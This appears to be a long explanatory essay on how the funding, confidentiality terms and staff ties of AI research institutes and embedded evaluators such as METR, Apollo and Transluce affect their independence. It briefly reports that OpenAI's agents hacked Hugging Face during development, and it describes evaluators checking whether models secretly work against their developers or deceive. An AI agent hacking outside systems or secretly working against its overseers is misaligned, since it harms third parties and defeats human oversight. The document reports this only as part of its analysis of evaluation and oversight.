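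The Partnership could probably manage if one company left, since the others would still be paying, but it would lose more than half of its income if they all stopped giving at once. Unrestricted funding (money for an organization's general work) prevents a company from tying its gift to a project, but the company can still decide not to give next year.

The Partnership has used its freedom for some mildly awkward work. In a 2025 report, it found that efforts to make AI more transparent largely leave out the effects on workers. It lists this work among its achievements for the year, alongside praise from a Salesforce executive. But telling companies to disclose more about workers is much less awkward than publishing an estimate of how much their products reduce pay.

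Some research needs funding given for a specific purpose. The Hastings Center, an American bioethics institute, used to accept only unrestricted gifts from companies. Its *Policy on Acceptance of Gifts and Grants from Corporations and Corporate Foundations* explains that the old rule didn't account for the fact that scholars can study some industry practices only in partnership with industry. The wage study has the same problem, because an unrestricted grant doesn't come with any data.

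#### The AI Safety Fund

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with more than $10 million pooled from the four companies and several philanthropic donors. The Meridian Institute, a separate nonprofit, was to administer the fund with help from a committee of outside experts, company experts and people experienced in making grants.

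If Google dislikes a paper about its model, it can't cancel the researcher's grant from a pooled fund by itself, because the money no longer belongs only to Google. But if the contributing companies chose who received grants, a researcher who offended one of them would have to ask the same companies for the next grant.

The fund's purpose also limits what it can support. The Forum set it up mainly to pay for better ways of testing models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone to make a weapon. This work is important, and a developer might even welcome a warning in time to fix the problem. But the economists studying wages would have to find other funding, because their research falls outside that purpose.

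#### Stanford's five kinds of source

In 2019, Stanford HAI said it aimed to combine federal research money, foundation grants, individual gifts, corporate gifts and corporate research grants. Two of these five kinds of funding come from companies, and a rich donor near Stanford may well have made their money in technology. Stanford HAI did not say what share each kind would provide. If one provided 80% and the other four 5% each, the concentration by kind would be 0.65, the same as in the first example.

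If an AI company withdrew its gifts, HAI's professors would lose research assistants and computing time, but the tenured ones would keep their jobs.

### Endowments and founding donors

An endowment is a sum that an institute invests permanently, spending a small part of its value each year. An institute that spends 4% a year needs a $250 million endowment to support a $10 million budget. Few institutes manage this because it takes 25 years' worth of budget in one gift.

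The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, one of the best-known examples, had net assets of $1.32 billion in June 2025, more than 15 times SFI's. No donor could close it by withdrawing a grant. But donors can still restrict what their gifts pay for, and $429 million of those assets came with such restrictions. If an AI company endowed a centre to study productivity, the centre might never be free to use that money for research on wages.

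A single rich founder can have a similar effect for a while. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, set up the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle in 2014, and he and later his estate provided most of its money. Such an institute scores close to 1 for funding concentration, but a funder that doesn't sell AI products has little reason to mind what the institute publishes.

The Allen Institute's funding has since become more varied. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and the chipmaker Nvidia announced $152 million of support for its work on open models, about half from each. This made the institute less dependent on the estate. But a lower concentration score is no improvement if the new funder has more to lose from the research than the old one, and Nvidia profits when people build more AI.

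### Refusing corporate money

Some institutes avoid the problem by taking no money from companies. The AI Now Institute, a New York research group that criticises the power of large technology companies, refuses corporate donations. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, accepts money only from nonprofit funders and individuals, according to IAPS's *Governance*.

If an institute has a rule against taking corporate money, no company can threaten to cut a grant, and the institute doesn't have to decide case by case which corporate gifts are safe. The rule is also easy for readers to understand. But the institute has fewer sources of money, so it may depend more on one or two foundations. It also has less to offer a company in return for data, although a company can share data with researchers it doesn't fund.

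The rule also depends on what counts as corporate money. An engineer at an AI company can give as an individual, and a foundation that owns shares in the company can give as a nonprofit. IAPS says it also refuses any funding it believes might compromise its independence. This would let it turn down such gifts, but it would have to make that judgement about its own income.

### Funders whose wealth depends on the same companies

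Suppose an institute has five equal funders: an OpenAI engineer, an early investor in Anthropic, a foundation with a large holding of AI shares, a labour ministry and a family trust that made its money in farmland. Counted separately, they give a funding concentration (the sum of squared income shares) of 0.20. But if AI shares collapsed, the first three might all stop giving. Counting those three as one funder with 60% of the income raises the concentration to 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.44. Losing all three would cost the institute $6 million of its $10 million budget, so its $4 million reserve would last eight months, compared with two years if it lost only one funder.

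Treating the three funders as one assumes they would always leave together. If the link between them is weaker, the institute can instead add 0.24 × r to the original 0.20, where r runs from 0 for unrelated funders to 1 for funders who always leave together. If r is 0.5, the concentration is 0.32. Nobody can measure r precisely, but ignoring it means assuming it's zero.

Transluce, the nonprofit evaluator, reports that in 2025 it received 32% of its revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. It took nothing from AI developers as organisations, so an ordinary ban on corporate money wouldn't have changed its income. If an institute with the budget and reserve in the example lost the combined 38% of its income, it would have about a year to replace it.

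The share of Transluce's revenue that comes from AI wealth could be higher than it reports, because Transluce counts donors as developer employees only if they worked for a developer when they gave. Someone who left Anthropic in March and donated Anthropic shares in April wouldn't be counted, and neither would an outside investor. Still, few other evaluators disclose this much about their funding.

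Foundations can have similar links. The OpenAI Foundation's main asset is its stake in OpenAI. Coefficient Giving, one of the largest funders of AI safety research, gets much of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and early investor in Anthropic. The AI Safety Fund combines money from companies and philanthropists, and two of its philanthropic contributors, Jaan Tallinn and Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, also invested in Anthropic's first large funding round.

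These links are likely to become more important. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). Coefficient Giving also funds Redwood Research, one of the two groups OpenAI brought in after its agents hacked Hugging Face. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI increasingly depends on how much the companies being scrutinized are worth.

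#### Gifts without instructions

Unrestricted gifts from individuals don't carry instructions from a company. All the employee donations Transluce reported for 2025 were unrestricted, and Transluce refuses any money that would give a funder editorial control or put a subject off limits. An Anthropic engineer who gives to an evaluator may be worried about what Anthropic is building, and may be pleased if the evaluator finds a serious fault. Anthropic's management can't order the engineer to stop giving, and a hundred employees are unlikely to agree on what they want from a report.

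Employee donors also have little to gain financially from trying to soften a critical evaluation, because one evaluation will rarely change the value of a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. A group of employees is a much safer source of money than a company that can cancel an evaluator's contract and access in the same week.

But individual donors can influence research without representing a company. Scientific American makes this point about Jeffrey Epstein's relationship with a Harvard research programme, whose offices he visited more than 40 times between 2010 and 2018. Its larger complaint was that rich individuals can choose lines of inquiry simply because they can pay for them. If most AI donors worry about catastrophic risks, more researchers will evaluate those risks, while economists may struggle to find funding for a study of support workers' wages.

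Employees' gifts also depend on the company because, until it lists its shares, staff can usually sell them only when it allows them to. A delayed sale could therefore leave several nonprofits short in the same year, even if nobody intended it. A crash in AI shares would do the same on a larger scale, possibly just as developers were cutting their own safety teams to save money.

While donations are plentiful, an institute can protect itself from some of this by selling donated shares as soon as it receives them and keeping its reserve in cash or government bonds. Transluce already holds no shares in AI developers as an organisation. An ordinary American stock market fund is a poor place for such a reserve because much of it is now invested in the companies that build AI or supply the chips.

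## Access, confidentiality and staff ties

Meta did not pay the outside academics who worked on its studies of the 2020 US election, and the academics leading each paper had the final say over its text. But only Meta's staff could work with the raw user data, so they ran the analyses that they and the academics had planned together.

The project also had an independent observer, Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Writing in *Science* in 2023, Wagner judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy but advised against copying the arrangement, because the academics had only "independence by permission". They needed Meta's approval for each experiment and, because they could only request data they knew existed, relied on Meta's researchers to tell them what the company held.

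An institute that studied wages could have a large enough endowment to pay its economists for decades and still need the AI company's sales records. To get them, it would probably have to sign a confidentiality agreement, and it would then need the company's permission to publish anything it learned from them. Its economists might also hope to work for the company one day, at a much higher salary.

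### METR's work inside Anthropic

METR is a good test of this kind of dependence because it takes no money from AI companies. Its funding comes mostly from donations, plus a small contract from the European AI Office. It refuses gifts from employees of the leading AI developers, a stricter policy than that of Transluce, which got more than a third of its 2025 revenue from such employees. METR does accept "significant free tokens" from developers. Companies bill for the use of a model by the token, a fragment of text, so METR gets free use of the products it studies.

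An evaluator could avoid most of this dependence by testing only the public version of a model, but Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests miss too much. Some dangers arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before release. OpenAI's agents, for example, hacked Hugging Face at a much earlier stage of development than outside evaluators usually get to test. Other dangers depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model.

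METR worked inside Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own AI research. If the speed-up is large, each new model arrives sooner and there is less time to find the faults in the last one. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR, but it supplied free tokens, which METR mostly used to analyse the data.

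While this work was going on, Anthropic widened METR's access. On 15 October, it announced "employee-like access" for a METR team in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six people got company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

METR published its findings on 5 November. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

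Whether METR was free to judge what it saw is a separate question from whether anyone else can check its judgement. An evaluator can be free to judge and still have to ask readers to take its word. A company's own employee may be less free, but can publish a result with all the data and code others need to check it.

#### METR's freedom to judge

METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but its headline finding was not a hard test of that freedom. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in September that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI and that the industry should slow down. METR's estimate supported that argument. Its finding that Anthropic's product was improving twice as fast might also appeal to prospective investors in the company.

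In its public risk report in August, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but still less than twofold. METR also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but said the overall figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

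The public wording was not false, but readers would have taken it to mean a figure further from two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as its main findings, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR could not have said this with much authority without seeing the private evidence.

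METR (2026) was blunter in its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, writing that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion that the risk was very low. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff, and METR found the sample too small and the questions too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic on that evidence alone, but it accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

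Three months later, Anthropic allowed METR to conduct a much deeper review, so this kind of criticism did not end the relationship. But in both reviews METR agreed with Anthropic about the level of catastrophic risk. Nobody yet knows how the company would treat an evaluator that found the risk unacceptably high in the month of a product launch.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, partly because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Banks must by law admit these supervisors, who can order them to change what they are doing. METR has no legal right to be inside Anthropic and can't order it to change anything, and Anthropic could ask it to leave.

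Gyges wrote in September, before METR published its findings. Those findings weaken the claim that METR could not be a meaningful check, because METR told the public something that Anthropic's own report had left out, but they don't affect the point about authority. Losing the free tokens would be an expense for METR, but it could not continue this line of work without access, and its staff must know that when they write criticism.

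#### The evidence Anthropic removed

Under its agreement with METR, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published assessment. METR could tell readers that Anthropic had done so, and whether any findings depended heavily on the removed information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

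METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It says the table and notes in the text cover every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. Some of the missing evidence was hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked METR to remove.

Readers can still check part of the argument and challenge METR on the benchmarks. METR's main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. On that index, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable analyses, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models.

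METR found other evidence more persuasive than the benchmarks, though. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that Anthropic cut the analysis of what might stop research from speeding up further, and that METR's team had not expected much acceleration. Something they saw at Anthropic presumably changed their minds, and the public can't see most of it.

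The confidentiality matters more because the hidden evidence was unclear. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were quite unsure how to put it together. Another team could have reached a different figure from the same files. AP (2026) conveyed less of this uncertainty, summarising the assessment as a finding by "an independent monitoring group" that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year before.

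Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a strong reason, because if fast AI-driven research is dangerous, a detailed account of how to do it would spread the danger to any rival that read it. But the same details are valuable trade secrets, which Anthropic would want to keep secret even if they were harmless. An outsider can't tell how much each motive contributed without reading the deleted passages.

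The breadth of the right is a bigger worry than how Anthropic used it here, because almost everything an evaluator learns inside a company is non-public. In the wage study, the same right would cover the sample size and perhaps the estimate itself. The economists could tell readers that something important was missing, but readers could not work out how much pay had fallen.

METR has become more open about missing evidence. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic showed METR both the full and the redacted drafts, so METR could compare them. The *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that Anthropic relied heavily on non-public evidence, but METR did not review whether leaving that evidence out was appropriate. The November assessment clearly improves on that by including a table of what was missing.

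METR also restricts what its own staff can see. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename. These rules give companies a reason to trust METR with secrets, but they also leave fewer colleagues able to notice when a researcher has misread the data.

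A UK parliamentary committee asked Anthropic for the full report, and Anthropic refused. Parliamentary committees can formally demand documents, but they have little power over a company in San Francisco. The US Congress has more, and Mowshowitz backs a call for it to subpoena Anthropic. A government agency that already handles secrets, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, could also read the full report and say whether it agreed with METR's judgement, without making the evidence public.

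### Anthropic's contract with Accenture

Anthropic also pays the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the company. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that when Anthropic announced the arrangement, it admitted that this was not ideal and that pooled or government funding would be better.

Losing its paid contract with Anthropic would barely affect Accenture, which had revenue of nearly $70 billion in 2025. METR receives no fee, but it can't assess Anthropic's research without Anthropic's cooperation. Someone who judges independence mainly by payments might therefore worry about the wrong evaluator.

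But Accenture has other business with Anthropic. In December 2025 the two companies announced a partnership to bring Claude to large businesses and train about 30,000 Accenture staff on it. A report that Claude was unsafe would make it harder for Accenture's consultants to sell their services. Under Anthropic's own criteria, an independent evaluator should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture may well meet both criteria and still have a good commercial reason to want Claude to succeed.

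### OpenAI's four assessors

In September 2026, after Anthropic had promised to admit outside evaluators, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them "employee-like access" too. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations. The organisations' announcements and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) describe their tasks and some of their terms.

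| Assessor | Task | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six staff for four months, and two public reports |
| Goodfire | Study models' internal workings to monitor and debug training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
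| Transluce | Review OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar faults | Six weeks, and no published results on internal-only models |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an OpenAI employee's. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who takes part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These checks are sensible, but it is odd for the company being assessed to judge its assessors' conflicts of interest.

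Transluce can ask for more access as the work proceeds, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. Such a record makes it harder for a company to refuse. If an economist could write "we asked for the customer list in March and the company said no", the company would have to defend its decision in public.

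The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is harder to accept. Transluce will have access to at least one such model. If it finds that OpenAI's tests miss deception in that model but not in any released one, the public won't hear about it. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will, however, receive the complete findings, and it can act on them by stopping OpenAI from releasing a model.

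Apollo's terms deal with redactions more carefully than Anthropic's agreement with METR. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. This rule would stop a crude attempt at censorship but would help less against one justified by confidentiality, since most unfavourable findings from inside a company rest on something confidential. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work in public an essential part of the deal.

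#### Conversations with employees

Apollo can't publish anything based on a conversation with an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. OpenAI has a fair reason for the rule, because an employee may be mistaken or know only part of the story. But it means an engineer's warning could end up in the report as a note that OpenAI declined to confirm a statement.

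Apollo's staff must also involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone not on an approved list, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said interviews matter because employees "tell you what you're missing". The academics at Meta had the same problem.

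OpenAI replied that the assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. An approved list gives employees written proof that they are allowed to talk, which they may want after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute that involved contact with METR. But the list also lets managers know who has been talking, and someone with bad news may not want them to know.

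In principles issued in September, OpenAI had already asked for time to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Such a delay is normal for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but immediately publishing a finding about wages or the quality of OpenAI's tests poses no comparable danger.

Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily let in credible assessors, but concluded that the company had not kept Altman's promise. Both judgments seem fair, because the assessors' six weeks with selected files gave them far more access than most outsiders have had, but far less than an employee has.

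### The AI Evaluator Forum's standards

OpenAI told NPR that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations, but companies and evaluators have some drafts to work from. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators, published a standard, AEF-1, in December 2025 and an open letter about embedded evaluators in September 2026.

AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for calling an evaluation independent. Under Section 2.2, the company whose system is being tested must not control the evaluator organisationally or financially. Section 2.3 requires the evaluator to publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy. Section 2.4 requires it to disclose potential conflicts clearly, and includes specific questions about matters such as shareholdings and staff who also work for the company. The evaluator answers these questions in a checklist that it can publish with its results. Transluce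 plans to use the standard to document its conditions at OpenAI.

More than 100 people, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and a member of METR's policy staff, signed AI Evaluator Forum's letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) in a personal capacity. The letter lists five conditions, and the agreements that companies signed in the autumn meet them to different degrees.

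To be independent, evaluators should have full editorial control and disclose their conflicts. No AI developer should own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or pay them according to what they find. METR appears to meet these conditions at Anthropic, apart from the redactions. Accenture probably doesn't, because of its partnership to sell services based on Claude.

Companies should give access to several outside organisations with different expertise, and encourage them to publish their disagreements with each other and with the company's staff. OpenAI has four assessors but has given them largely separate tasks, so they may have few questions on which to disagree with each other.

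Evaluators should disclose their methods, findings, access and terms, and should be able to speak directly to the company's board. The company may redact a report only within a fixed time, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. Anthropic's right to redact "any non-public information" was broader. But most of what it removed might have counted as intellectual property, so a narrower clause might not have given readers much more evidence.

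A company should not be able to retaliate against evaluators by suing them or cutting off their funding because it dislikes their conclusions or their reasonable choice of methods. This protection would help an evaluator that depends on fees. For METR, the main risk is losing access to the company's offices and systems, and a company can always give another reason for ending a pilot. A fixed term during which the company could end access only for a stated breach would offer more protection.

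Evaluators should see what the company's own senior risk assessors see, except sensitive data about customers and other third parties, and should be able to talk to staff one to one. Transluce's and Apollo's terms at OpenAI fall well short of this. Anthropic promised something much closer to it in its October announcement.

Several signatories run evaluation organisations, which would get more work if companies adopted these terms. The terms would also bind evaluators, so the letter does not serve only their commercial interests. Its main weakness is that no company has to follow it. The signatories want the conditions codified and enforced, and they describe embedded evaluation as a supplement to broader public access.

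Broader access would also make findings easier to check, because a second team can repeat a test on a released model but not 15 confidential interviews. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, stressed that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

### Staff who move between companies and evaluators

An evaluator's staff may have worked, or may want to work, for the company they are assessing. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1 handles this badly. The question on its checklist is whether anyone on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the company or a direct competitor. Someone who left the company last month or starts there next month could truthfully answer no.

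Scientific journals also ask authors about past interests. *PNAS* considers interests from the 48 months before submission relevant, and the disclosure form used by many medical journals covers 36 months. The period matters because people can still have friends, shares and loyalties at a company after they leave it. Bak-Coleman also complains that AEF-1 is about 19 pages long but doesn't draw on the large literature about conflicts of interest, while the medical editors' policy is about one page.

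Bak-Coleman gives examples of staff ties. Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on AI persuasion and contributed to the GPT-4o system card, then co-wrote a Transluce report evaluating that model. Tom Cunningham, an economist, left OpenAI in September 2025, joined METR and worked on a report that covered OpenAI. The AEF-1 checklist for that report doesn't list his previous job at OpenAI.

Cunningham complained that OpenAI's economists were becoming an advocacy arm, so it would be hard to argue that he was lenient toward the company. A reader might just as easily suspect a grudge. A one-line disclosure of the job would have let readers allow for either bias.

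The most awkward case is METR's assessment of Anthropic. One of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but the checklist recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman's source is the disclosures section of METR's report, so METR seems to have told readers more than the checklist required. But the disclosure only gives readers a reason for doubt. Because most of the key evidence is redacted, they can't recheck the work to see whether the talks made a difference.

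#### Competitors, friends and donors

AEF-1 bars the company under evaluation from controlling the evaluator. It doesn't expressly bar control by a rival of that company, but it does require disclosure of a rival's shares in the evaluator. Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, a private company now assessing OpenAI. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, though there is no public evidence that it has any control. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire has an unusual number of ties for an independent assessor, and it is unclear which of the two developers it has more reason to please.

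When the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology write treatment guidelines, they count a panel member's tie to a company if the company makes a competing product. The member may join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations the tie affects.

Personal ties are harder to write rules for. AEF-1 asks about shares held by a spouse or dependant, and Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator who gives his shares to his sister. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges, who quotes this, notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside. AI safety is a small field, and many of the people who understand these models well enough to test them know each other.

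Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. METR's rule against gifts from developers' employees doesn't cover gifts from their investors. Its published list of supporters includes Schmidt Sciences, which Eric Schmidt co-founded, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is Jaan Tallinn. Both men were early investors in Anthropic. Tallinn has warned about the dangers of advanced AI for years, so it seems unlikely that he would want METR to overlook them, but his investment may still matter to readers of METR's report on Anthropic.

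No disclosure form can resolve the remaining objection, that the hope of future access can influence an evaluation today. Every embedded evaluator has this interest, so listing it in each report would soon become a formality.

People involved in the forum responded to Bak-Coleman's first essay by pointing him to AEF-1. Their response prompted his second essay, published on 3 December 2026, which neither the forum nor METR appears to have publicly answered so far. METR's stated policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its reports.

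#### When to step aside

Transluce requires staff to report potential conflicts of interest when they carry out or oversee an evaluation meant to inform the public. At a minimum, it bars anyone who works for a developer, or has a significant financial interest in it, from evaluating that developer's systems. Interests held through a spouse or dependant count, and the policy covers board members and some contractors as well as employees. For lesser conflicts, Transluce can take the person off the work (recusal) or have others check their work more closely.

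Transluce also discloses with its results whether it has received money from the developer, the developer's immediate competitors or their employees. This partly addresses Bak-Coleman's complaint about rivals. But Transluce's fixed rule on employment, like AEF-1's, covers only current employment, so Transluce has discretion over former employees and people with a job offer. OpenAI's protocols for its four assessors include "cool off periods", which normally means a set wait before someone moves between a developer and an assessor.

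A total ban on former employees would deprive evaluators of a lot of expertise. Someone who has trained a large model at OpenAI knows which records to ask for and which reassuring graphs to distrust. The cardiologists' rule would suit such people, because it would let them explain how the company works without voting on the conclusions.

Talks about a job call for a stricter rule, since the person can usually choose when to have them. If the AI company offers one of the wage study's economists a post at four times the salary, the economist should tell the institute that day and stop working on the paper. A colleague without an offer should recheck any work the economist did after the talks began.
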